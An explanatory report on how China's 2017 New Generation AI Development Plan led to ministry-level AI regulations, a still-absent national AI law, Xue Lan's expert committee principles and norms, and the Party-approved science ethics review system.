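# From China's 2017 AI Development Plan to its national system of science and technology ethics review

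## What did the 2017 Plan promise on AI law and ethics, and which laws followed?

China's State Council, the central government cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 Plan) in July 2017. Most of its goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030 concern research and industry, but some are for China to establish ethical norms, regulations and eventually laws for AI. Chinese authorities have since pursued these governance goals in two ways. The internet regulator and other ministries wrote binding rules for online services such as recommendation feeds and chatbots. The Communist Party and the State Council built a national system of ethics review that covers all of science and technology, including AI.

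### Laws, regulations, opinions and norms

The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, passes the country's laws, and its Standing Committee does so for most of the year. The State Council, the executive branch, directs the ministries. The Party has authority over both the legislature and the State Council. The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for the year, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), commits lawmakers to referring major questions to the Party's central leadership, which also approves the longer-term programme of bills. Xi Jinping chairs one of the Party commissions at this upper level, the Central Comprehensively Deepening Reform Commission, which approves major reform documents.

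A government bill usually starts in a ministry, goes to the State Council for approval and then moves to the legislature. The law firm ADVANT Nctm (2026) describes an example in which the central bank drafted a revision of its own governing law. A State Council meeting provisionally approved the draft on 21 May 2026, and it was due to go next to the legislature's Standing Committee.

Administrative regulations, which the State Council issues itself, rank below laws. More than 600 are in force, according to figures from vice justice minister Wu Zeng in Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*. The same figures show that the State Council sent the legislature 60 bills and made or revised administrative regulations 165 times between 2021 and 2025. Regulations issued by one or more ministries rank below those of the State Council and usually have titles such as "provisions" or "measures". They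 bind companies even if the title includes the word "interim". But under China's Legislation Law, a ministry can add to people's duties only where a law or a State Council regulation gives it a basis, and the only penalties it can create on its own are warnings, public criticism and limited fines.

A policy "opinion" is an instruction from the leadership to officials about what to pursue. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, for instance, sets out how the cabinet wants AI to spread through nearly every industry between 2025 and 2035. A company can ignore an opinion without breaking the law, but an official who ignores one disobeys a superior. Nobody is obliged to follow a voluntary norm, such as a set of principles from an expert committee.

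The 2017 Plan is a policy document, like the opinions. China Justice Observer's legal database entry, *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)* (2017), lists it as "government policy" that is still valid nationwide. In the cover notice to *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the State Council told every province and ministry to "carefully implement" the Plan. This instruction applied to officials and imposed no duty on developers.

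### The three steps

Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) translated the Plan in full in *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan' (2017)*. The governance goal comes last in each of the Plan's three steps, and its wording changes from one to the next.

The State Council wanted a first set of AI ethical norms, policies and regulations "in some areas" by 2020. The 2025 goal drops the limit to some areas, adds "laws", and calls for systems of norms and policies, though all of this needs to reach only "initial establishment". Alongside these texts, it calls for "the formation of AI security assessment and control capabilities", which the state must be able to exercise. By 2030 the laws and regulations are to be "more comprehensive", alongside a system of ethical norms and policy, but no new kind of goal is added.

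The Plan also set targets for the core AI industry to be worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

### What Part V asks for

Part V, on "guarantee measures", sets out the content of the legal goal. The heading of its first section refers to laws, regulations and ethical norms "that promote the development of AI", so the drafters saw law as a way to support the industry at least as much as to restrain it.

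In the 2017 Plan, the State Council ordered research on civil and criminal responsibility in AI applications, and on privacy, property and information security. It wanted a system for tracing what an AI application did and holding someone to account, which would require the law to define the responsible party and the rights and duties that follow. It wanted safety rules first for driverless cars and service robots, which already had a fairly good base of use, and it wanted them quickly, "to lay a legal foundation for the rapid application of new technology". The tasks on ethics are vaguer. They include a "multi-level judgment structure" for moral questions, an ethical framework for people and machines that work together, and a code of conduct for people who research and design AI products.

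Section 4 deals with security (*anquan*, which also means safety). The State Council asked for research on AI's effects on national security and for an early-warning mechanism. It was concerned about jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. Supervision was to run from an algorithm's design to its application, with one tier holding designers accountable and another overseeing use. Officials were to evaluate AI systems for complexity, risk, uncertainty, interpretability and likely economic impact, develop test methods and indicators, and build a test platform that works across fields. They were also to punish data abuse, invasions of privacy and conduct "contrary to moral ethics" more heavily, while encouraging companies to discipline themselves.

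### Who was to deliver it

Part VI gives overall coordination to a leading small group, a body of senior officials who settle matters that cut across ministries. The group dealt with reform of the science and technology system, and its tasks included advancing AI legislation. An AI Plan Implementation Office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) was responsible for daily work. An AI Strategy Advisory Committee was to study long-range questions and assess major policy decisions. In 2019 the Implementation Office set up the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee to work on norms.

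These arrangements all concern science policy. Part VI gives no role to the legislature or to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which later led the drafting of most of the binding rules.

### The binding rules

*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, goes through the AI regulations one by one and classes them as ministry regulations and lower-ranking official documents, so none is a law or a State Council regulation. Four that apply to online services took effect before the end of 2025, and a fifth followed in 2026.

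| Subject | In force | Whom it binds | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Services that select, rank, filter or push content by algorithm | No unreasonable price discrimination; a switch to turn personalisation off; a mode for minors |
| Deep synthesis (generated or altered voices, faces, images and text) | January 2023 | Providers and the firms that supply their technology | Clear labels on face swaps and synthetic voices; separate consent for editing someone's face or voice |
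| Generative AI | August 2023 | Services open to the public in mainland China | A record of where training data came from; removal of illegal content, with retraining to prevent it |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | September 2025 | Providers and the platforms that spread the content | A visible or audible label, and a hidden one in the file's metadata |
| Human-like companion services | July 2026 | Services that offer lasting emotional interaction | No virtual intimate relationships for minors; intervention when a user is in danger |

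The first three all require a provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator, which bears directly on the "assessment and control" half of the 2025 target. A generative AI service that completes the full procedure gets a filing with the national Cyberspace Administration. An application that just calls a model someone else has already filed needs only a registration with the local office. In both cases, the operator must then show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

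The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that, by 31 October 2026, the national office had recorded 1,245 filed services and local offices had recorded 955 registered applications. September and October brought 133 new filings and 224 registrations. These figures show that officials can make providers assess a service and can keep a list of what is on the market, but they do not show how rigorous the assessments are.

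The mechanism also covers less than the 2017 Plan did, since only influence over the public triggers it. The generative AI rules do not apply to a company that only does research or uses a model internally, so a developer can train a powerful model without filing anything under them until it offers a service. The duties that 解 and colleagues describe do not cover effects on employment, the Plan's first concern. Technical standards fill some of the gap. By August 2026 China had nearly 200 key standards for AI, according to a vice minister of industry and information technology in Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). A standard may supply a test method, but the total does not show how many standards concern security.

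Three general laws rank above these regulations: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The last two date from 2021. The Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017, a month before the State Council approved the Plan, so it can hardly be a result of the Plan. In October 2025, the legislature took up an amendment that added AI to that law. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) reported that the draft at its second reading provided for state support of basic AI research, algorithms and infrastructure, better ethical standards, and stronger risk monitoring and safety regulation. In China Daily's *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (2025), Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the legislature, presented it as an attempt to balance development and security. The Standing Committee passed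 the amendment that month, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It is the only provision in national law on governing AI as such, and it lists tasks for the state without placing new duties on developers.

Legislation on driverless cars has taken longer, although the State Council singled it out for speed in 2017. The Road Traffic Safety Law dates from 2004. A revision with a chapter on autonomous vehicles was on the State Council's legislative list for 2025, but was delayed to 2026 and had its first reading that August. According to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the draft makes the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that happen while the self-driving function is on. The ordinary rules apply when the function is off, and to cars that only assist a driver. The draft also covers insurance. It directly addresses the Plan's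 question about responsibility, but only for traffic violations. By then, more than 57,000 kilometres of Chinese road were open for testing and demonstration, so practice in this field is well ahead of the law.

### The AI law that has not arrived

In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became famous, the State Council "quietly announced" work towards a single law for the whole field, in the words of DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). The State Council's plan for 2024 listed a draft Artificial Intelligence Law among the bills being prepared for the legislature, the National Law Review noted.

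The push for an AI law then lost momentum. In March 2025 the head of the legislature promised more research on AI. MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025) interpreted this as caution, at a time when industry was asking for room to grow and rivalry with the United States was intensifying. Two months later the law had not moved up the State Council's list of priorities, according to Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025).

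The legislative plans for 2026 bring an AI law no closer. The NPC Standing Committee lists 15 bills already under discussion, 19 due for a first reading, and a third group that others are to research and draft, with a reading "as circumstances allow". AI appears near the end of the third group, as a project on the "healthy development" of AI rather than as a titled law. In the preface to its own plan, as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), the State Council promises to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI. But no AI law is among the 14 bills it lists for submission, the 28 more in reserve, or the 24 administrative regulations to write or revise. The law has therefore lost the formal place it had in 2024, although the official language about it has become more favorable.

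Officials kept using that language through the year. In July the spokesman of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency (not the Party's reform commission), promised to speed up the AI law, TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reported. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, another official of the agency, spoke of faster "basic, comprehensive" legislation. Caixin's report of the remarks, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), stated that China still had no unified national law on AI. The Standing Committee closed its session on 6 November. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that the committee had adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, revised the Water Law, and ratified the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's list included neither an AI law nor the road traffic revision.

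CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) translates a complete draft of a national AI law, but scholars wrote the draft as a proposal and it has no official standing. Provinces and cities have begun to legislate on AI themselves, and Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes their efforts as exploratory steps toward later rules on AI safety. On why the national law is slow, Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told the Global Times (2026) that AI legislation is a problem for the whole world and must balance regulating the technology with safeguarding it.

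### Was the 2025 target met?

The Plan's wording makes it hard to tell whether its legal goal was met. The Plan gives figures for its industrial goals but no figure or test for the legal one. "Laws and regulations" could require at least one law about AI, or it could cover whatever binding rules there are. "Initial" requires very little, though "system" might require more. The State Council called for annual and mid-term assessments of the Plan's progress but did not specify what a finished legal framework would include.

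Those who think China met the target consider the rules as a whole. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* assesses progress against the 2025 date and finds that the foundational architecture "has largely taken shape", with the three general laws as pillars and the AI regulations around them. 解 and colleagues also judge the regulatory system basically formed, although the period they consider runs from 2022 to the companion rules of 2026. A defender of this view can add that the word "comprehensive" comes from the 2030 step, so the Plan did not promise a comprehensive law by 2025.

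The fact that Caixin reported and the planning agency's own wording both count against this claim. In November 2026, Wang's aim was to put up the "four beams and eight pillars" of a system of AI laws and regulations, an idiom for the main frame of a house. If the frame still had to be built ten months after the deadline, it is odd to call the system established, even initially.

The first reading is stronger if we consider only the text, because the text sets a low bar, and by 2025 China had both binding regulations and a working procedure for assessment and filing. That reading is much weaker against Part V, where the State Council set out what it wanted the law to do. None of the regulations that 解 and colleagues list covers service robots or who pays when an AI system injures someone, and the driverless-car rules are still a bill. By the end of 2025, China had a fairly dense set of rules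 for AI that communicates with the public online, but not much law for other kinds of AI.

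## What did Xue Lan's committee write, and what force did it have?

The National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (the Expert Committee), a small group of advisers, wrote the first national AI ethics texts to follow from the 2017 Plan. Its chair is Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Expert Committee published eight governance principles in June 2019 (the 2019 Principles) and a longer set of ethical norms in September 2021 (the 2021 Norms). Neither text is binding.

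### The Expert Committee and its chair

Sources disagree on when MOST set up the Expert Committee. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives February 2019. New America's *Translation* (2019) gives March, citing Xue. February is the more likely date for the formal decision, because the Plan's Implementation Office, which includes 15 ministries and commissions, created the committee and held its annual work conference on 15 February, the latter according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. The members may have started work in March.

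The committee had seven members. Xue, Li Renhan, Huang Tiejun, Gao Qiqi and Zeng Yi came from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhou Bowen came from the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi from Megvii, a facial recognition company, so two companies that develop AI helped write the principles for developers. No member represented a ministry, a court or the public.

MOST wanted policy recommendations and suggestions for international cooperation from the group, but gave it no power to license, inspect or punish anyone. The group's main job for 2019 was to draft the Principles. According to the official note published with the Principles, the members collected suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and consulted various parties. The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting.

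Xue had advised on the Plan since November 2017 as one of 27 members of its strategic advisory committee, but held no regulatory power. At the launch of the Principles, Xue told Zhang (2019), in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*, that AI had raised new problems of privacy, machine ethics and safety, and pointed to deepfakes (convincing fake videos made with AI). Xue also denied that lax regulation explained AI's fast growth in China.

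### The eight principles

The Expert Committee addressed the Principles to "various parties related to AI development" and rarely assigned a task to a specific party. Five of the eight principles are fairly general.

| Principle | What the Expert Committee asked for | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony and friendliness | AI that serves human well-being and fits human values; no abuse or malicious use | Developers and users |
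| Fairness and justice | Removal of bias from data collection, algorithm design, development and application | Developers |
| Inclusivity and sharing | AI that saves resources; smaller gaps between regions; help for disadvantaged groups; no data or platform monopolies | Government and large companies |
| Respect for privacy | Limits at every stage of handling personal data; a way for people to withdraw their consent | Companies that hold data |
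| Open collaboration | Exchange across disciplines and borders; a widely accepted international framework | Governments, universities and companies |

English translations of the first principle include the phrase "respecting human rights", but the Chinese is closer to "the rights and interests of humans". *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a report by MERICS, a German research institute on China, warns against reading liberal democratic values into the phrase. MERICS takes "societal security", in the same sentence of the principle, to mean stability, with the collective good, as the Party defines it, ranking above individual freedoms.

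Even the more concrete requests leave developers a lot to decide. To remove bias, a developer needs a definition of fairness, but *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) reports no consensus on one. Group fairness requires an algorithm to give groups, such as men and women, the same chance of a favorable decision, while individual fairness requires similar decisions for similar people. Some definitions are incompatible, so a developer who meets one may fail another.

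**Secure/safe and controllable.** The Expert Committee wanted developers to keep improving the transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability of AI systems. People should "gradually" become able to audit and supervise a system, trace what it did and trust it. Systems should also resist interference. At the end of the principle, the Expert Committee called for forming "AI security assessment and management capabilities", almost exactly the Plan's goal for 2025, but did not say who should form them.

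Because the principle has no deadline or minimum standard, the developer of an opaque system can claim to follow it as long as the system is getting less opaque. There was a technical reason for this caution, since the methods that would help put such principles into practice were not yet mature enough for widespread commercial use. Wu, Huang (the Expert Committee member) and Gong describe four of them. Testing compares a system's outputs with what its makers intended. Formal verification proves mathematically that the outputs will meet a specification for every possible input, but verifying even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every large case. Interpretation is meant to explain how a model works inside, and provenance records the history of its data, algorithms and decisions for later audits.

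Under the principle of **shared responsibility**, developers, users and others involved should have a strong sense of social responsibility and follow laws, ethics and standards. The Expert Committee wanted an accountability mechanism that clearly defines the responsibilities of developers, users and the people AI serves. People should also know when an AI application may carry risks for them. The principle responds to the Plan's call for accountability but does not settle who is accountable. For example, if a hospital's diagnostic software misses a tumor, the principle provides no rule for dividing the blame between the hospital and the developer.

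**Agile governance** is a way of regulating technology that changes faster than lawmakers can act. Regulators issue limited rules early, watch for problems and then adjust the rules. The Expert Committee called for finding and resolving risks promptly while AI continues to develop, for better technical tools and management, and for applying the Principles throughout a product's life.

In Sinica's podcast interview *Agile Governance*, the host introduced Xue as one of the architects of the concept in China. Xue explained it at a public meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders convened in Washington in April 2026. According to the transcript in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), published by I-AIIG, Xue's institute at Tsinghua, he said regulators should act quickly, accept that the rules will have some holes and update them later, rather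 than always trying to be accurate and comprehensive. He also said government and companies should stop playing "cat and mouse" and work on risks together. Regulators should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, he said, unless there is a clear danger to the public interest.

According to the China Development Research Foundation's summary of a 2024 Beijing forum, Xue argued that companies and the government need to cooperate because neither knows enough alone. Companies do not know what worries the government most, and officials do not know what risks the technology may bring. At the 2026 forum, Xue applied the same approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Xue cited a study that found security problems in 36.8% of 3,984 add-on "skills" for the agent tool OpenClaw, according to the foundation's summary of that session. Xue wanted regulators to shift their attention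 from what AI systems write to what they do, and to define the responsibilities of users and platforms.

Agile governance makes sense for harms that show up early and can be repaired, but it is much less suited to sudden or irreversible harm, because an update would come too late. Close cooperation also gives companies a say in which risks count. The Expert Committee partly addressed sudden or irreversible harm in the principle's last sentence, where it called for continued research to anticipate risks from "increasingly advanced AI", so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. But it did not define advanced AI, name a specific risk or propose what to do if researchers found one.

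### What the Principles left out

The 2019 Principles met the Plan's request for a first set of ethical norms a year ahead of the 2020 date. They also address privacy, accountability and security assessment, but contain nothing specific on civil and criminal liability, driverless cars, service robots or jobs. They omit the Plan's early-warning mechanism and heavier punishment for data abuse, and reduce its ethical framework for people and machines working together to a call for harmony between them.

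The Principles also have no enforcement body, penalty or procedure. Under them, developers have nothing to file and no one to ask for approval, and people harmed by AI have nowhere to complain. Ethics review, the central tool of the later national system, does not appear in the text.

It did appear in a pledge drafted by industry at about the same time. On 31 May 2019 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association of universities and technology companies led by a think tank under MIIT, released a draft of 18 articles. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) has the full text. Signatories would "implement ethical reviews" and ensure that humans could promptly take over an AI system. They would keep testing algorithms for discrimination by race, gender, nationality, age and religion, and help retrain workers whose jobs AI had replaced. The pledge was more practical than the Principles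 in several places, and a company that signed it would at least have made a promise in its own name. But the draft had no penalties either, only a commitment to accept "society's supervision".

### Did companies follow the Principles?

In June 2020 Xue said that the Principles had attracted much public attention and that more AI companies had released internal management policies based on them (Dou, 2020, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*). This is weak evidence, because Xue led the group that wrote the Principles and the report names no company and gives no number. In the same interview he said that companies should collect less user data and protect it better, so their privacy practices still fell well short of the fourth principle.

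MERICS found that Baidu, Tencent and Megvii had published ethics codes with similar ideas about safety, human oversight, privacy and accountability. This similarity does not show that the Principles prompted the codes, since Tencent's, the most detailed of any Chinese company's at the time, dates from 2018, before the Expert Committee existed. Few companies had turned their commitments into concrete procedures. Megvii had done so on paper, with an ethics committee that could investigate internally, hear from whistleblowers and make recommendations to the board. But one foreign expert listed as a member reported never having joined, and MERICS could not establish whether the committee had changed anything.

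Zeng Yi expected local governments to apply the Principles more concretely in AI pilot zones, starting with Beijing and Shanghai. By October 2019 there were six such zones, according to vice science minister Li Meng in Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). Their main purpose was to integrate AI with the economy and society, so the number of zones is weak evidence of how many companies followed the Principles.

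There is still a good case for starting with voluntary principles. The Expert Committee wrote the Principles in about four months, while the first of the binding rules for AI services took effect only in March 2022. A legal duty to make AI explainable would also have been hard to meet in 2019, when the methods for doing so were immature. Experts at the launch told Zhang that the text would guide lawmakers as well as scientists, and Liu called it the basis for future legislation in a CGTN broadcast. In Washington, Xue described a similar sequence of principles, then general laws, then regulations for new kinds of AI. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law fit this sequence, but the Cybersecurity Law, which Xue also mentioned, is older than the Principles.

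The Principles were not binding, and companies often had a financial reason to ignore them. MERICS found companies reluctant to adopt safety procedures that took time and money. The government was also a major customer for facial recognition and for tools that identify ethnic minorities. MERICS argues that this was consistent with the leadership's priorities, which rank security and stability above individual privacy. But it gave companies little reason to treat the Principles as a limit on what they could sell. The Principles are therefore easier to defend as an agenda for later lawmakers than as a restraint on companies at the time.

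### The 2021 Norms

The Expert Committee released the 2021 Norms on 25 September 2021 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. In an interview on the website of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, Xue argued that small problems, if ignored, can build up until all of society opposes a technology. He said the Norms would give companies clear rules and government departments a useful guide.

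AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has all 25 articles in English. Six basic requirements apply to everyone: advance human well-being, promote fairness, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen accountability, and improve people's understanding of ethics. Another 18 duties apply to four kinds of activity.

| Activity | Who carries it out | Main duties |
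|---|---|---|
| Management (5 duties) | People who make policy, set standards, allocate resources or supervise | Stay within the limits of their power; respect privacy, freedom and dignity; monitor risks and set up early warning |
| Research and development (4) | Researchers and product developers | Refuse unethical work; improve data quality; make systems verifiable and traceable; strengthen ethics review to avoid bias |
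| Supply (4) | Companies that make, operate or sell AI | Tell users that a product contains AI and what its limits are; make it easy to leave the AI mode; prepare emergency and compensation plans |
| Use (5) | Buyers, consumers and operators | Assess products before use; avoid misuse; report security flaws and gaps in the law; learn to operate AI safely |

The most important addition in the 2021 Norms concerns human control. The Norms say people should be able to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction at any time and stop a system from operating, whereas in 2019 controllability was a quality for developers to improve. They also make humans ultimately responsible for AI. Their management duties apply to officials as well as companies. The Norms bring back the early-warning mechanism from the 2017 Plan. Ethics review now appears, but only in one article on bias, which does not say who should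 carry it out or how. The 2019 clause on more advanced AI has no direct counterpart in the Norms.

Many of the articles sound like law, with phrases such as "must not" and "it is forbidden". But CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) points out that the Norms specify no means of enforcement or punishments. The Expert Committee explains the Norms and guides their implementation, and other organizations "may" write more detailed rules. AGORA's database lists the text as proposed but not yet enacted, which is misleading because the last article puts it into effect on publication. The OECD's policy database more accurately lists it as active and non-binding.

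### The Expert Committee since 2023

The Expert Committee probably still exists, at least on paper, but there is no clear sign that it has done any work as a group since the reorganization of MOST in 2023. A July 2026 biography, Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026), calls Xue its director, and Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* calls him its chair. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups* lists Zeng as a member from 2019, with no end date. However, both of the committee's main texts are older than the reorganization. Xue and Zeng remain prominent in debates on AI governance, but when they spoke in Washington in April 2026, I-AIIG introduced them as the heads of their own institutes and did not mention the committee.

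## Why did science ethics reach the Deepening Reform Commission, and what did it approve?

While the Expert Committee was writing its AI texts, the Party was building the broader system of science ethics review. The Central Comprehensively Deepening Reform Commission (the Deepening Reform Commission) approved both of that system's founding documents: a plan for a national ethics committee in July 2019 and a general policy on science ethics in December 2021. The evidence suggests that a scandal in genetics is more likely to have prompted the first decision than the 2019 Principles, which came out five weeks before it.

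### What the commission's approval adds

The Party created the commission in 2013 as a "leading small group" to push through a programme of reforms, and upgraded it to a commission in 2018. At least two dozen leaders of ministerial rank sit on it under Xi Jinping. *Xi's Control Room*, by Grünberg and Brussee, describes its usual procedure. Each year the commission picks its priorities and assigns them to groups of ministries and Party departments, which write the drafts and appear to report back while drafting. The commission approves the finished document at a meeting where Xi explains how officials should carry it out, and later reviews reports on their progress.

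A ministry benefits mainly from the commission's rank. Chinese ministries compete with one another and cannot give orders to their equals, but the commission outranks all of them and, in practice, the State Council. In a later book chapter, *The Central Commission for Deepening Reform as Policy Accelerator*, Grünberg and Brussee found that officials treat a policy as in effect once the commission has passed it, often weeks or months before a state body issues it. But the commission is a Party organ with no formal authority to make state law, so its approval alone does not create new legal duties for companies.

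The commission's approval of a document is also weak evidence that it interests Xi personally, because the commission considered 516 documents at 61 meetings between early 2014 and the end of 2021, or more than eight per meeting. Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, sees no sign that Xi has managed AI rules in detail, although he has done so in other fields. In Sheehan's account, Xi sets the direction, and scholars, companies and ministries argue over the content.

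### The two decisions

The commission made its first decision on science ethics on 24 July 2019, when it approved a plan to form the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee (the National Ethics Committee). Xinhua's readout of the meeting lists the plan first among the 11 approved documents, ahead of texts on intellectual property, traditional Chinese medicine and a national park for the Great Wall. The commission called for better rules, sounder governance mechanisms and stronger supervision of science ethics. The readout mentions AI only as a technology that new regional medical centres should use.

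A week later, China Daily's *National science and technology ethics committee* (2019) explained that China lacked a rigorous way to evaluate the ethics of research and technological development. Officials had still not released details of the plan in late August. Sources disagree on when the committee was established. *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* gives October 2019, while *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology* gives 2020.

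On 17 December 2021 the commission approved the "Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics" and four other documents. Xinhua's headline mentioned those on the national market, government supervision and universities, but not the one on ethics. Xi told the meeting that science should serve human well-being, respect the right to life, be fair, keep risks under reasonable control and stay open and transparent.

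A fuller Chinese version of the readout says the Party's central leadership formed the National Ethics Committee. The readout, which does not name AI, records an instruction to apply ethics requirements to every field of innovation, from research through to development, and to watch for risks early. The commission also told officials not to define ethics problems too broadly, a warning that ethics review should not slow technology in general.

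### Gene editing or AI?

In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had altered the genes of two babies to make them immune to HIV. Hundreds of Chinese scientists condemned the experiment. It was also a failure of ethics review, because it involved fabricated review forms. According to *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*, the forgery made the government realise that its existing system could not deal properly with risky research.

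Plans for some kind of national committee were public more than three months before the Expert Committee released the Principles. In early March, ASCP's *China Creating New Committee To Oversee Clinical Trials Following “CRISPR Babies” Experiment* (2019), a digest of a report by the health news site STAT, described an overhaul of medical research rules that included "a powerful new national medical ethics committee". That may have been a separate proposal, since the body approved in July covers all the sciences. In May, Lei, Zhai and Qiu (2019) reported in *Reboot ethics governance in China*, a comment in Nature, that MOST and the National Health Commission had been reflecting on what the scandal revealed about Chinese research. When the committee was approved, Research Professional News linked the decision directly to the gene-edited babies.

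Some scientists wanted a national body for reasons that may well predate the scandal. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Recommendation for Establishing a National Bioethics Commission* (2019), published on 1 March, summarises a study of the life sciences and proposes a commission under the State Council. The study does not mention He, and it lists as a current regulator a health commission that the government had replaced in 2018. According to the study, a foreign research team whose drug trial failed review at one Chinese institution could look for another, and some scientists sought review only when they were about to publish. A hospital's ethics committee might answer to several departments, but nobody supervised how well it worked.

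The study proposed subcommittees on subjects such as stem cells, laboratory animals and food safety, but none on AI. It also criticized how China registered, certified and supervised ethics committees, and the 2022 policy calls for work on all three. Any review system would need something similar, so the match does not prove that officials used the study. It does show that the biomedical debate could have produced this design without AI principles.

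Evidence of concern about AI among top leaders also predates the Principles. Xi had called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable in a 2018 speech. On 21 January 2019 he told provincial and ministerial leaders to speed up legislation and work on an early-warning system for risks in science and technology. Xinhua's *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks* lists the fields he had in mind: AI, gene editing, medical diagnostics, self-driving vehicles, drones and service robots. Xi was speaking more about national security than ethics, but he mentioned AI and gene editing together before the Expert Committee existed.

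Zhai Xiaomei, who co-wrote the Nature comment and was a deputy director of the health commission's ethics experts, made the same connection after the July decision. She told Wang (2019), in *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech*, that rapid progress in life sciences and AI had created an urgent need for a top-level body. She said that different departments had different standards and that projects were escaping oversight. Her main example was still gene editing, whose effects can pass to later generations, but the National Ethics Committee later formed three subcommittees, for life sciences, medicine and AI.

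AI is therefore a plausible secondary reason for the 2019 decision, but this does not show that the Principles caused it. The commission normally votes on a document after ministries have drafted it and reported back. Five weeks is very little time for that, so work on the plan had probably begun before 17 June. MOST may well have been preparing the Principles and the plan at the same time, which would explain why their dates are close.

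The case for a link is stronger for the 2021 decision. *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (Sheehan 2022) treats MOST's draft policy on science ethics and the 2021 Norms as parts of one approach, in which the ministry set ethical guidelines and relied on companies and researchers to supervise themselves. People in the ministry who had worked on AI principles could easily have influenced the broader policy, and the term "agile governance" appears in both. However, MOST published the draft two months before the Expert Committee released the Norms, so the finished Norms cannot have prompted it. The department responsible for research supervision and integrity wrote the draft, not the AI Plan Implementation Office, which set up the Expert Committee. Neither the readouts nor the policy cites the 2019 Principles.

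### From a ministry's draft to Party policy

The Ministry of Science and Technology released the draft, titled *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021), for public comment on 28 July 2021. The commission passed a version in December, and on 20 March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council published the final text, the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022) (the 2022 Opinions). The draft already contained the five principles and the in-house committees, but several other provisions changed in the final text.

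| Subject | MOST's draft, July 2021 | 2022 Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| National Ethics Committee | The "highest" body for advice, review, regulation and coordination | Guides, coordinates and promotes the system; draws up the list of high-risk activities |
| High-risk activities | Officials to study making a list | A list, compulsory registration, and a second look by experts at the results of reviews |
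| Research on people or laboratory animals | Committee approval where ethical risks are high | Committee approval without that limit |
| Bans on offenders | Temporary or permanent, from state-funded work or from the relevant research altogether | Temporary, from state-funded work |
| New legislation | Research on laws for "key areas" | Research by 2025 on laws for areas such as life sciences, medicine and AI |
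| Academic society | None | A national society for science ethics |

The final version therefore requires more review than the draft but provides for less punishment of individual offenders. It describes the National Ethics Committee more modestly, but gives it a specific job that the draft assigned to no one. It also adds an instruction for journalists to avoid overgeneralising about ethics issues, which reflects the commission's warning about stretching ethics too far.

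The title still included the word "Guiding" when the commission met in December, but the word had been dropped by March. CSET's translators regard the change as a downgrade in authority, which may be right by title alone, but the issuer matters more here. The draft came from one department of one ministry, while the final text came from the offices that serve the Party leadership and the cabinet. Those offices instructed every region and department to implement it conscientiously, an order MOST could not have given to the health or industry ministry on its own.

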